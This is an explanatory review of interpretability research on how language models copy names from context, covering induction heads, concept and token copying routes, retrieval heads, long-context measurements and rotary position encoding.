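Hayase and colleagues compared how many tokens a model must process under each method, using random passages of 100 characters. Running the model over a passage's own tokens required 23.5 on average. The exact method of Vieira and colleagues would need about $2 \times 10^{30}$. The method of Phan and colleagues needed 73, or 25.6 if the software stored and reused earlier computations. Hayase and colleagues' own method, which also discards sequences that the tokenizer would never produce, needed 24.2. All of these except the exact method require little enough computation for a test on a single name.

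It is less clear how much we lose by discarding those sequences. Phan and colleagues found that trained models give them very little probability, and Hayase and colleagues' method came within 0.02 bits per character of the original token model. But Vieira and colleagues, who include them, got a surprisal of 0.53 bits per byte for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.66 when they counted only the standard tokenization. They conclude that unusual tokenizations had a substantial share of the probability.

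Discarding unusual ways of dividing an invented name into tokens probably affects the two contexts differently. In the context with a source, the name has already appeared divided in one way, and a model that copies it token by token will give that division more probability. Without a source, the probability may be spread more evenly across divisions, so we may underestimate the name's probability in the control context and overstate the copying gain. Running the approximate method of Vieira and colleagues on both contexts would show whether this matters.

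Byte-level models avoid the conversion. The main model of Wang and colleagues chooses among 256 possible bytes at each step, so we can read an English letter's rank and surprisal directly from its output, as with the 2018 model. Some other designs group bytes into chunks inside the network to save computation, but still predict the text byte by byte. Byte sequences are longer than subword sequences, since a typical subword token covers about four bytes. Wang and colleagues found that byte models predicted text better than subword models with the same number of parameters, but worse than subword models trained with the same amount of computation. In languages other than English, a character may take several bytes (a Chinese character usually takes three), and its surprisal is the sum of the surprisals of its bytes.

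## How attention heads copy a name

A large copying gain shows that a model used the source occurrence of a name, but not how it did so. Researchers have traced copying in small transformers to pairs of attention heads in different layers, and have found heads that behave the same way in much larger models.

### Two heads in two layers

Suppose a text mentions "Mrs Dursley" and later contains "Mrs" again. To copy "Dursley", a head at the second "Mrs" has to attend to "Dursley". But a query that represents "Mrs" would normally match the earlier "Mrs", and copying that token would be useless. The token "Dursley" doesn't itself indicate that it came after "Mrs".

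Two heads can solve this problem together, as Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) explain in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*:

1. A *previous-token head*, in an earlier layer, attends from each position to the one before it and copies information about that token forward. The vector at "Dursley" then also represents the "Mrs" before it.
2. An *induction head*, in a later layer, computes its keys from these updated vectors. Its query at the second "Mrs" matches the key at "Dursley", so the head attends there and raises the logit of "Dursley". (Logits are the scores that the softmax function turns into the model's probabilities.)

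If $t_i$ is the current token and $t_j$ is an earlier one, the induction head works with this information:

| Vector | Position | What it represents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Query | $i$ | the current token, $t_i$ |
| Key | $j$ | the token before position $j$, which is $t_{j-1}$ |
| Value | $j$ | the token at position $j$, which is $t_j$ |

The head therefore attends to positions where $t_{j-1} = t_i$ and makes $t_j$ more likely to come next. Olsson and colleagues analyze these two steps separately. The query-key circuit determines where a head attends, and in an induction head it hardly depends on the token at the attended position. The output-value circuit determines how the attended token changes the prediction, and in an induction head it raises that token's own logit.

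The weights store this procedure rather than a list of word pairs, so it works for any two tokens. A transformer can therefore copy a name that never occurred in its training data.

Some models may use a different mechanism. In OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that the earlier head attends from the second "Mrs" back to the first and copies its position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends to the token there. This works only if the network's vectors contain position information, as they do in GPT-2 and in the 2018 model of Al-Rfou and colleagues.

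### Evidence for the circuit

Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic define an induction head by what it does with a random sequence of tokens that appears twice in a row. During the repeat, the head must attend to the token that followed the current one the first time, and its output must raise that token's logit. This resembles the test with the invented name, except that there is no surrounding passage.

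Members of the same team had already worked out the mechanism from the weights of a small model with attention heads but no feedforward sublayers. In the 2022 paper, the team followed 34 models through training and measured how much better each predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. At first the difference was less than 0.22 bits. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, it rose to about 0.58 bits and then stayed there in models of very different sizes. Induction heads formed in the same period. The exception was a one-layer model, which developed no induction heads and improved very little.

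In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models predicted the last token of "Dursleys" much better after the change, because the name had already occurred several times. They were worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Two things that happen at the same time in training may still be unrelated, so the team altered the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. In the altered models, each key was a mixture of the keys at the current and previous positions:

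$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

The models learned $\sigma(\alpha)$, a proportion between 0 and 1, separately for each head. With this change, a head no longer needs a previous-token head, because its keys already contain information about the preceding token. One-layer models improved too, and deeper models improved earlier.

The strongest evidence came from ablation, or disabling a component to see what depends on it. In small models without feedforward sublayers, disabling the induction heads removed almost all of the improvement in prediction from the 50th to the 500th token. The result was less conclusive for small models with feedforward sublayers, and the team had no ablations for its largest models.

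It did find induction heads in a model with 13 billion parameters. One of them also attended to the corresponding words when a sentence appeared in English, French and German. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, describes the two-head circuit as sufficient in a small two-layer model and the mechanism as more complex in larger ones.

Larger models also have more of these heads. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counted 13 to 15 induction heads in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters. Models with an extra component for copying had only four and copied better. Disabling a single head in an ordinary model may therefore have little effect, because other heads do the same thing.

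Olsson and colleagues also made the more controversial suggestion that induction heads might account for most of the ways models benefit from context. According to *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, later work found that models rely mainly on other heads when they learn a task from a few examples. That finding matters little for how models copy names.

### The invented name, letter by letter

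Nobody has traced these circuits in the 2018 model. The following illustrates how induction heads could have copied "zjakdmu bmijwxn", but the model may have done it differently.

The character before the "z" is a space. Almost every word in the seed follows a space, so matching the space doesn't favor "z" over other letters, and the model did assign "z" a low probability. After the "z", matching that one letter is enough to find the "j".

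The next letter is harder. Both "j" and "m" occur twice in the name, each time with a different letter after them:

| Last two letters received | Letters that follow the last one in the name | Correct next letter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| zj | a, w | a |
| dm | u, i | u |
| bm | u, i | i |
| ij | a, w | w |

A head that matches only one letter would attend to both places. Another problem is that, by the end of the surname, the model can also copy from the part of the target it has already received. After "bmij", the text contains "ja" twice, once in the source and once in the target, but "jw" only once.

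Suppose an induction head gives a score of 6 to every position after a "j" and 0 to the roughly 510 other positions in the window. The softmax then assigns 0.23 of the attention to the "w" and 0.47 to the two "a"s together, so the head promotes the wrong letter. If a match on both "i" and "j" scores 9, while a match on "j" alone still scores 6, the "w" gets 0.86 and the "a"s get 0.09.

The 2018 model correctly predicted the "w". In English spelling, "a" is much more likely than "w" after "j", so the model probably used more than the last letter.

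Matching two characters isn't always enough either. Other words in the seed begin with "b", so matching a space and a "b" doesn't single out the surname "bmijwxn". If the model found the "m" by matching text, it probably also used the "u" at the end of the first name.

A long match doesn't guarantee the right prediction. After receiving all of "zjakdmu" and the space, the model ranked the "b" of the surname only second. Induction heads raise the logit of the token they copy, but other parts of the network can raise the logits of other tokens too.

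### Matching more than one token

Current models have heads that can do this kind of matching. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) built sequences by arranging a few fixed chunks of random tokens, such as "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a", in random order. The token "c" comes before "a" in one chunk and before "b" in another, so a model has to use the tokens before "c" to predict the next one.

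Three models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, learned to predict these sequences from the context. Some induction heads in early layers attended to every token that had followed the current token earlier in the context. Others in later layers learned to attend to the one from the right kind of chunk. Disabling all induction heads reduced the two smaller models to chance performance and made the largest much worse. Disabling the same number of other heads had little effect.

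The researchers also tried a sentence about visits to San Antonio and San Francisco that returns to the Alamo near its end and stops at "San". A head in a late layer attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while one in an early layer attended about equally to both.

Previous-token heads seem to supply the additional context. One such head copies information from each token to the next position, so each position also represents the token before it. A previous-token head in a later layer can copy this combined information forward again, so each position represents two earlier tokens, and so on. When Saanum and colleagues disabled one previous-token head in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, an induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it almost completely lost the ability to distinguish those from the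 right context.

Copying heads can also choose between earlier occurrences without relying on longer matches. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) studied these heads on novels and describes cases in which they copied the right token from an occurrence that usually shared no preceding token with the current text. Something other than a literal match must have guided the heads to those occurrences.

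### Copying whole words

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that models have *concept induction heads*, which copy the meaning of a whole word or name. They call the familiar kind, which copy token by token, *token induction heads*. Token-by-token copying explains translation poorly because a phrase and its translation can have different numbers of tokens, as the French "pommes de terre" and the English "potatoes" do, so a head cannot simply move along one while the model writes the other.

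The idea of two routes comes from the psychology of reading. People can sound a word out from its letters or recognize it as a whole. A patient whose brain injury had damaged the ability to sound words out read "canary" aloud as "parrot".

To find concept induction heads, the researchers tested whether a single head carries information about more than the next token. Take the word "waxwing", which divides into "w", "ax" and "wing":

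1. Write some random tokens followed by "waxwing". On a new line, repeat the random tokens and add only "w".
2. Make a corrupted version by replacing everything on the first line with other random tokens, so that "waxwing" no longer appears.
3. Run the model on both versions. In the corrupted run, replace the output of one head, just before the final "w", with its output from the intact run.
4. Measure how much this raises the probability of "ax" after the "w".

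A head that copies only the next token would help to predict "w" but not "ax". If replacing its output makes "ax" more likely, the head was probably carrying information about the whole word. For a concept $c$ with tokens $c_1, c_2, \dots$, the *concept copying score* of head $h$ is

$$\mathrm{ConceptCopying}(h) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\left[P_h(c_2) - P(c_2)\right]$$

where $P$ is the probability in the corrupted run, $P_h$ is the probability after the replacement, and $C$ is a set of 1,024 names and other terms. The *token copying score* uses random tokens $r_1, r_2, \dots$ instead of a word and measures the first one:

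$$\mathrm{TokenCopying}(h) = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\left[P_h(r_1) - P(r_1)\right]$$

The researchers calculated both scores for every head in four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b. Few heads scored highly on both. They also checked whether concept heads simply copy any several tokens at once. The largest effects on the second token of a random sequence were at most a third as large as those on the second token of a real name or term.

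The two kinds of head also attend to different parts of a word. When Llama-2-7b is about to copy "windowpane", which it divides into "window", "p" and "ane", its token heads attend to "window" and its concept heads attend to "ane". The last token is a sensible place to find the word's meaning, because the network has processed the whole word only at that point. Across all heads in this model, the token copying score correlated with attention to the next token at 0.63, and the concept copying score correlated with attention to the last token of the word at 0.44.

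Single heads have small effects. The highest concept copying score in Llama-2-7b was 0.0011, so that head raised the second token's probability by only about a tenth of a percentage point. The ablations, which disable many heads at once, are better evidence that the two routes matter.

### What happens without token heads

For the ablations, Feucht and colleagues gave the models a list of ten words and had them produce a second list. Depending on the task, this contained the same words, their translations, or their synonyms or antonyms. In a "nonsense" version, the model had to copy random tokens. The researchers disabled the heads with the highest scores by replacing their outputs with averages from ordinary text. In Llama-2-7b, they found the following:

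| Task | Without token heads | Without concept heads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copying nonsense | fails | little change |
| Copying English words | little change | little change |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | little change | much worse |

The model can copy an English word by either route, but it can copy random tokens only by the token route.

These scores cover only the first token of each word. When Feucht and colleagues disabled the top 32 token heads in Llama-2-7b and had it copy a full sentence, it paraphrased the sentence instead. The original begins "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines". The model wrote "I have reread my comments on his lines" and rearranged the rest. When Llama-3-8b had to copy a short program with its own token heads disabled, it wrote a different program that did the same thing.

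Concept heads can carry a word's meaning from one language to another. The researchers took these heads' outputs while a model translated a word from Spanish to Italian, then inserted them while it translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model often produced the Chinese translation of the Spanish word.

The separation is less clear in some models. Disabling the concept heads in OLMo-2-7b also damaged nonsense copying, and disabling the token heads in Pythia-6.9b also damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms. The researchers have no good explanation for this, but they note that Pythia was trained on far less text than the other models and suggest that its two routes may be partly fused.

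### Why an invented name tests mainly the token route

A model can't have learned a meaning for the name "zjakdmu bmijwxn" in training. A concept head may be able to convey that the text is about a certain person, but not how the name is spelled. The model has to get the letters from the source, most likely through token heads. For "Elizabeth", a concept head could instead supply the queen's identity, and later layers could spell her name from memory.

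A model that fails to copy an invented name may therefore still copy real ones well, just as Llama-2-7b still copied English words without its token heads. Success with an invented name is evidence about the token route, but it is little evidence that the model can follow a person through a story by meaning. The test also doesn't show which route a model uses for a real name when both are available.

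This is an inference, because Feucht and colleagues used lists of random tokens rather than invented names. An invented name appears in sentences about a person, and a model might build up a temporary representation of the whole name as it processes them. Nobody has repeated the ablations on a character model either, where almost every word consists of several tokens, so the difference between copying a word and copying its tokens could be even larger.

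### Changing the name that the heads receive

If certain heads copy a name, changing the name at the source should change the name they promote. Dahiya and Blondin (2026) tested this in *Copying Before Suppression*, using Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters.

The prompts looked like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". For a short time early in training, the models gave a higher probability to "John", the name that appears twice. At its lowest point, the released 160-million-parameter model gave the correct name the higher probability in only 32% of prompts. Some heads apparently copied the repeated name when they should not have.

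The researchers first looked for heads that made the answer worse. When they replaced these heads' outputs with fixed averages from prompts in which no name was repeated, the models' preference shifted toward the correct name. This showed that the heads worsened the answer, but not that they copied "John", because they might have responded only to the repetition.

So in a second experiment, the researchers made a donor prompt for each original prompt that changed the name at the first mention but not at the second. They then replaced the selected heads' value vectors at the first mention in the original prompt with those from the donor prompt. The original prompt's text stayed the same, including both mentions of "John".

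If the heads only detected repetition, the swap should not have made them promote the new name. In fact, the logit of the repeated name fell and that of the substituted name rose in every model:

| Pythia model | Heads changed | Repeated name | Substituted name | Three-name margin (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 160M, trained separately | 12 | −0.48 | +0.55 | +0.41 (0.31 to 0.52) |
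| 160M | 21 | −2.03 | +2.26 | +0.97 (0.81 to 1.14) |
| 410M | 17 | −0.73 | +0.75 | +0.60 (0.44 to 0.74) |
| 1B | 22 | −0.36 | +0.42 | +0.21 (0.13 to 0.32) |

The three-name margin is the logit of the correct name minus the higher of the logits of the repeated name and an unrelated third name. A change in the difference between two names' logits multiplies the odds between them. The swap shifted the odds between the repeated and substituted names by a factor of about 70 in the released 160M model and about 2 in the 1B model.

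This experiment applies the idea of the 2018 test inside the network. Al-Rfou and colleagues changed the name in the text, which could affect any part of the model, whereas Dahiya and Blondin changed only what a small set of heads received from one position. Their experiment doesn't need invented names, because the swap changes only the inserted vectors and leaves the weights and text the same, so recall cannot explain the difference in output.

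The experiment is also narrower than the 2018 test. Each name was a single token, so the heads did not have to copy a sequence of tokens. The name to be copied appeared in the same sentence, and the models were small and early in training. At that stage, the models usually ranked some other token above both names. In the released 160M model, this happened in 98.7% of prompts.

Later in training, other heads learned to lower the logit of the repeated name. At the low point, the most important of these heads in the 160M model gave less than 1% of its attention to the second "John". A thousand training steps later it gave 85%, and by the end of training 93%. This head makes "John" less likely, but a researcher who saw only its attention pattern might conclude that it copies the name. We therefore need to measure what a head does to the logits as well as where it attends.

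### When copying emerges in training

Models can learn to predict text fairly well before they learn to copy reliably. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Language Models "Grok" to Copy* by training models with 162 million parameters on 40 billion tokens. At intervals during training, they gave the models 50 sequences of random tokens, followed by the beginning of one of them, and checked whether the models could complete that sequence.

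The training loss leveled off after about 5 billion tokens, but the models copied poorly until 10 billion, and their copying accuracy rose sharply at about 15 billion. Induction heads formed first in the shallower layers and later in the deeper ones. The researchers compare the late rise in accuracy to "grokking", in which a model suddenly starts to generalize long after it has fitted its training data.

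Lv and colleagues also varied the batch size, which is how much text a model processes before each update of its weights. Models with different batch sizes all learned to copy after around 38,000 updates, even though some had seen four times as much text as others by then. The researchers concluded that when a model learns to copy depends on the number of updates, not the amount of text.

A later study of when induction heads form gives a different rule. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* estimates the number of training tokens, $N$, from the number of sequences in a batch, $B$, and the length of each sequence in tokens, $C$:

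$$N \approx e^{13.26}\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38}$$

This formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed values for models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. Doubling the batch size increases the required number of tokens by about 55% and reduces the number of updates by about 23%, whereas Lv and colleagues found no change in the number of updates. Models trained on sequences of 16 tokens or fewer formed no induction heads, probably because such short texts contain too few repeated pairs of tokens.

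The formula predicts when a head first starts to attend in the right pattern, while Lv and colleagues measured whether the model completed a sequence correctly with 49 others in the context. With their batch size and context length, the formula predicts the first induction heads after about 0.4 billion tokens, far earlier than the 15 billion at which copying became accurate. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different training data and tokenizers, but it suggests that a model can have induction heads long before it copies reliably among many alternatives.

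Concept heads may develop from token heads. Some of the strongest concept heads that Feucht and colleagues found in OLMo-2-7b had high token copying scores earlier in training, although the pattern was less clear in Pythia-6.9b.

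## How far back models copy from in ordinary text

Most of the evidence that attention heads can copy a name comes from random tokens, word lists and short prompts. In a novel or a news story, the last mention of a name may be one sentence back or thousands of words back. To measure how far back models copy in such text, researchers shorten the preceding text and see how much worse the predictions get, sort the target tokens by how far back each one last occurred, or alter the distant text and leave the recent text unchanged.

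Most of these studies report perplexity, the score based on average loss. A perplexity of 35 means the average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among 35 equally likely tokens. A 12% rise in perplexity means 0.16 more bits of surprisal per token.

### Recurrent networks and an added cache

In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) applied all three methods to an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network. It predicted whole words in Wall Street Journal articles and Wikipedia. With about 150 words of context in the news articles, or 250 in Wikipedia, its perplexity was within 1% of its perplexity with unlimited context. Shuffling everything more than 50 words back had no effect, but replacing those words with unrelated text made the predictions worse. The network seems to have kept a rough record of which distant words had occurred, but not of their order.

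The researchers then sorted the target words by where they had last occurred, and removed different parts of a 300-word context. On the news articles, perplexity rose by these amounts:

| What the researchers removed | Words that also occurred in the last 50 words | Words that occurred only further back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All text more than 50 words back | 3.5% | 12% |
| Only the earlier occurrences of the target word | 9% | 2% |

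The LSTM apparently copied words from nearby text. When a word had occurred only further back, removing its earlier occurrences affected the prediction much less than removing the rest of the distant text, so the network was mostly inferring such words from the topic.

In the invented-name test of Al-Rfou and colleagues, the name to be copied was roughly 75 words back. The LSTM result suggests that a recurrent network would have done worse than the transformer on this test. The evidence is indirect because this LSTM replaced every word outside its vocabulary with a single symbol, so it could not have spelled an invented name at any distance.

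Adding a cache helped the LSTM to copy from further away. The cache stores each earlier word $w_i$ with the network's internal state $h_i$ at that point, and compares the stored states with the current state $h_t$:

$$P_{\text{cache}}(w) \propto \sum_{i<t,\; w_i = w} \exp(\lambda\, h_i \cdot h_t)$$

$\lambda$ controls how strongly the cache favors the best matches, and the final prediction mixes the cache's probabilities with the network's own. The formula is close to the one for attention, but it directly gives a probability for each earlier word. For words whose earlier occurrences were all more than 50 words back, perplexity was 28% higher without the cache in the news articles and 53% higher in Wikipedia. The cache made predictions worse for words that had not occurred before, because it gave probability only to words that had.

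The same idea works for transformers whose attention covers only a short stretch of text. *Copy-Paste Language Models* tested whether models could find a seven-digit number in up to 64,000 tokens of filler. A model with a 256-token attention window scored 14.3 out of 100, and a version with a built-in copying component scored 99.4.

### Books and a window of 8,192 tokens

By 2021, some transformers could take in thousands of tokens. In *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?*, Sun, Krishna and colleagues (2021) examined the Routing Transformer, a model with 490 million parameters and a window of 8,192 tokens. It saves computation by restricting most of its attention to nearby text. Only its top two layers can attend to more distant text, which they do by sorting queries and keys into clusters and comparing each query with the keys in its cluster.

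The researchers scored about 220,000 tokens from 49 books in PG-19, a collection of books published before 1919, giving the model prefixes of different lengths. Overall perplexity stopped improving once prefixes reached about 2,000 tokens, so the other three quarters of the window seemed useless.

Some tokens did benefit, although the average did not show it. About 22,000 of the scored tokens had last occurred more than 2,000 tokens back, and the model's predictions for them improved steadily as the prefix grew to 8,000 tokens. A comparison model showed no such improvement. It had no clustering layers, and its heads attended only to the previous 256 tokens. Novels and other continuous books benefited from longer prefixes more than magazines and textbooks did.

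The model's gains on single tokens that recurred did not extend to copying sequences from far back. Sun and colleagues pasted an exact copy of the ten target tokens into the prefix at different distances. The model predicted the target very well when the copy was within the last 512 tokens, but a copy more than 2,000 tokens back did not help. An invented name usually takes several tokens, so this model would probably have failed to spell one at that distance.

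Word order mattered too, at least for tokens that had last occurred far back. When the researchers shuffled the oldest 6,000 tokens, perplexity on these targets was 172, almost as high as the 174 they measured after replacing those 6,000 tokens with text from another book. Shuffling leaves every source token in the context but separates it from its neighbors. Induction heads find a source token by the token before it, so we would expect this result if they did much of the copying.

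### Why recurrence alone does not prove copying

A model may also predict a recurring token from the topic, or from memory if it was trained on the book. A longer prefix helps with both by giving the model more clues about the subject and about which book the text comes from. Sorting tokens by where they last occurred does not separate these explanations from copying.

About 36,000 of Sun and colleagues' target tokens did not occur anywhere in the prefix, so the model could not have copied them. Its predictions for these tokens still improved as the prefix grew to about 5,000 tokens, so some of the improvement on recurring tokens up to that length probably had nothing to do with copying. Beyond 5,000 tokens, predictions kept improving only for tokens with a distant source. This is better evidence of copying, although the two groups may contain different kinds of words.

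In a more direct test, the researchers deleted the distant occurrences of the target tokens and, as a control, deleted the same number of random tokens instead. Deleting the distant occurrences raised perplexity on the targets, so the model was using those occurrences. If a target also occurred in the last 2,000 tokens, deleting its distant occurrences made no difference. So for a character whose name is on every page, the relevant distance is to the latest mention, and correctly predicting the name is little evidence of long-distance copying.

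In one case, the model predicted the "V" in the heading "Chapter V" of *Keith of the Border*, where the heading "Chapter IV" appeared 2,300 tokens earlier. When the researchers changed the earlier heading to "Chapter V", the loss on the later "V" rose by more than 10. Their perplexity formula uses natural logarithms, so the correct token became over 20,000 times less probable.

The edit barely changed the topic or the other clues to the book's identity, so the model must have been using the distant heading. It was not copying the heading, because the edit replaced "IV" with "V", and copying would have made another "V" more likely. The model had apparently learned to count chapters. A large effect from one distant token therefore shows that the model depends on that token, but we have to check the direction of the effect before we call it copying.

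The same problem affects comparisons between models. *Learning Length-Extrapolatable Recurrent Models* (2026) tests a training method called CST on tokens that benefit from long context. The method reduced the loss on these tokens by 0.0239 with 32,000 tokens of context, but also by 0.0092 with only a short context, so nearly two fifths of the gain came from better use of nearby text. On a collection of government reports, the short-context comparison was inconclusive.

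### Measurements with longer windows

Later models benefit from much more distant text. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested three models with 6 or 7 billion parameters on six books from PG-19. For one model, Yi-6B-200K, the average loss fell with every doubling of the context, from 2.105 with 2,000 tokens to 2.015 with 64,000. The plateau at 2,000 tokens was therefore probably a limit of the 2021 model rather than a property of books.

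When Hu and colleagues doubled Yi's context from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens, the correct token became more probable in 52.6% of cases and less probable in 43.7%. When they doubled it from 32,000 to 64,000, the shares were 39.8% and 35.4%. They conclude that distant text helps predict many tokens, though they suppose that only a few words in human writing depend on text that far back.

These counts are weaker evidence than they look, because any change to the input shifts the probabilities a little. Even irrelevant text might raise the probability of about as many tokens as it lowers. Gains exceeded losses by only 9 percentage points at the first doubling and 4 at the last. The models also became more confident with longer inputs, even when their top guess was wrong. When the top guess is correct, greater confidence raises its probability without any new information about that token, and the researchers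 suggest that this explains part of the falling loss.

Some of their other results do suggest copying. Nouns and adjectives gained the most, and in most word classes the first token gained more than the later ones. A token also tended to gain more if the five-token phrase ending in it was more common in the added text than in the original context, with a correlation of 0.31 to 0.53 depending on the model and context length.

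Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Context Dominance*, measured how much recent text a model needs to make a confident correct prediction. They took tokens that the model predicted correctly from the full context, with a lead of at least 20 percentage points over the second choice, and looked for the shortest stretch of recent text that gave an equally confident correct prediction. In government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters of 6,000 to 7,000 tokens, 75–80% of these predictions needed no more than the last 96 tokens. Three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters gave similar results.

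This is compatible with the findings of Hu and colleagues, because distant text can make a token more probable even if nearby text is enough to make it the model's top choice. When Vakilian and colleagues required the model's whole set of probabilities to stay nearly the same, rather than just the top choice, the model needed more context. Their main figure leaves out tokens that the model got wrong, so it doesn't measure how often a model fails to use a distant source.

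Few tokens depend on distant text, so a single document may contain too few of them for a reliable measurement. This problem affects Fang and colleagues' version of perplexity, which covers only tokens that the full context makes much more predictable. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) reports that documents with fewer than ten such tokens often gave unstable scores, some extremely large.

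### Retrieval heads

To find out which heads copy over long distances, researchers plant the source themselves. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, used a method called the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which a model has to find one sentence in a long, unrelated text. They gave every head a score as follows:

1. Insert a sentence (the needle) into the text, and ask a question that the model can't answer without it. In one test the needle recommends eating a sandwich in Dolores Park, San Francisco.
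2. Each time the model writes a token of its answer, find the position that receives the most attention from the head.
3. Count a copy if this position is inside the needle and holds the same token that the model is writing.
4. Divide the number of needle tokens that the head copied by the number of tokens in the needle. If the head copied nine of ten, its score is 0.9.
5. Average the scores over about 600 tests, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and the needle at ten different depths.

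Wu and colleagues call a head a *retrieval head* if its average score exceeds 0.1. Only 3–6% of heads qualified in the models they studied, and fewer than 1% scored above 0.5. Between 45% and 73% of heads never copied a needle token.

An induction head that copied from the needle would meet the same conditions, so the two categories can overlap. A concept induction head might not qualify, because it attends to the last token of a word while the model is writing the first. The score therefore mainly measures token-by-token copying, and it measures only attention, not the head's effect on the prediction.

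The researchers therefore also measured accuracy with the heads disabled. In a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and an 80,000-token window, disabling the 20 highest-scoring heads reduced accuracy to 63.6%, compared with 94.7% after disabling 20 random ones. With some retrieval heads disabled, the model often gave only part of the answer, such as naming the park but not the sandwich. With more disabled, it made up fluent answers, such as a visit to the Golden Gate Bridge.

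Disabling retrieval heads hurt recall much less than it hurt copying from context. When Mistral-7B-Instruct answered exam questions directly from memory, its scores stayed between 54% and 58% whichever heads the researchers disabled. When it had to extract answers from recent news articles, disabling 50 retrieval heads lowered its score by about 9 points, and disabling 100 lowered it by about 23.

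A few of the published examples come close to testing a model with an invented name. In one, the model had to paraphrase a sentence about the invented "Whispering Forest of Lunthera". With 100 random heads disabled, it still wrote "Lunthera", but with 100 retrieval heads disabled, it wrote "Lunthara Woods". In another example, "Virelia's Crescent Lake" became "Vire's Crest". These are single examples in short texts, but they suggest that spelling an unfamiliar name correctly depends on retrieval heads.

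### Different heads for different tokens

The set of active retrieval heads changes from token to token, but averaging over many tests hides this. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, applied the same two conditions to each generated token separately. In Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 13 heads were copying at any one step, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads did so at some point. The sets of heads active at consecutive tokens overlapped by only 28% (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either).

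The researchers then ran the model once at each step to see which heads were copying, disabled those heads, and ran the step again. Accuracy fell far more than when they disabled the same average number of top-ranked or random heads. Other heads, including several of the top 20, took over some of the copying, but accuracy still reached zero once the researchers disabled 20 of the active heads.

The larger drop comes partly from this design, which selects heads that are attending to the right token at that moment. Still, it shows that a list of the top 20 heads is an incomplete account of how a model copies a particular name. If the name has four tokens, a somewhat different group of heads may copy each one.

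The list also depends on how we detect the heads. *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) compared two detection methods, one based on attention at the start of the answer and the other on attention throughout it. Their lists for the model Qwen2.5-7B overlapped by only 22%, by the same measure as above.

Bayram's needles were random five-character codes, which, like invented names, a model can't recall from training. In another model, OLMo-2-7B, disabling the 87 heads on the list reduced accuracy from 100% to 0%, while disabling 87 random heads had no effect. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell only to 58%, so that list was probably incomplete or other heads could do the same work.

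### Rotary position encoding

Attention needs some way to represent the order of tokens. Most current open models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions. It divides the $d$ numbers in each vector into pairs and rotates each pair at its own speed. The match between a query at position $m$ and a key at position $n$ is then

$$q_m \cdot k_n = \sum_{i=0}^{d/2-1} |q^{(i)}|\,|k^{(i)}| \cos\!\left(\phi_i + (m-n)\,b^{-2i/d}\right)$$

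where $q^{(i)}$ and $k^{(i)}$ are the $i$-th pairs, $\phi_i$ is the angle between them before rotation, and $b$ is a constant called the base. With 128 dimensions and a base of 500,000, the fastest pair makes a full turn about every six tokens, and the slowest takes about 2.6 million. A distance of a few thousand tokens hardly affects the slowest pairs, so they can compare the content of two positions almost regardless of how far apart they are.

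Developers often raise the base to extend a model's window. Bayram found no sign that a higher base leaves a model with fewer retrieval heads. Llama 2, with a base of 10,000, had 42 such heads, and Llama 3.1, with a base of 500,000, had 47. The models also differ in training data and other respects, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the base.

The rotation speeds, however, clearly matter. Bayram set some of the dimensions to zero in 30 retrieval heads of OLMo-2-7B and measured how often the model still found the code in a text of 4,096 tokens:

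| Dimensions set to zero in each head (of 128) | Accuracy without the slowest dimensions | Accuracy without random dimensions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 98.5% | 100% |
| 16 | 88.5% | 100% |
| 32 | 17.5% | 98% |
| 48 | 11.5% | 87% |
| 64 | 7% | 37.5% |

Removing the 16 slowest dimensions from other heads in the same layers had no effect on accuracy. Removing them from the retrieval heads raised perplexity on ordinary text by only 0.9%, so a perplexity test would barely have detected the damage to copying. The effect had the same direction in all five models Bayram tested this way, but its size depended on how many heads the intervention covered and how they were chosen.

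### What long-context training adds

Developers usually train a model on shorter texts first, then on longer ones. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training*, followed this second stage in Hunyuan-A13B, Tencent's 80-billion-parameter model. They extended its context window from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens during 200 billion tokens of training. The number of retrieval heads rose, and the heads that had qualified as retrieval heads at the start scored higher.

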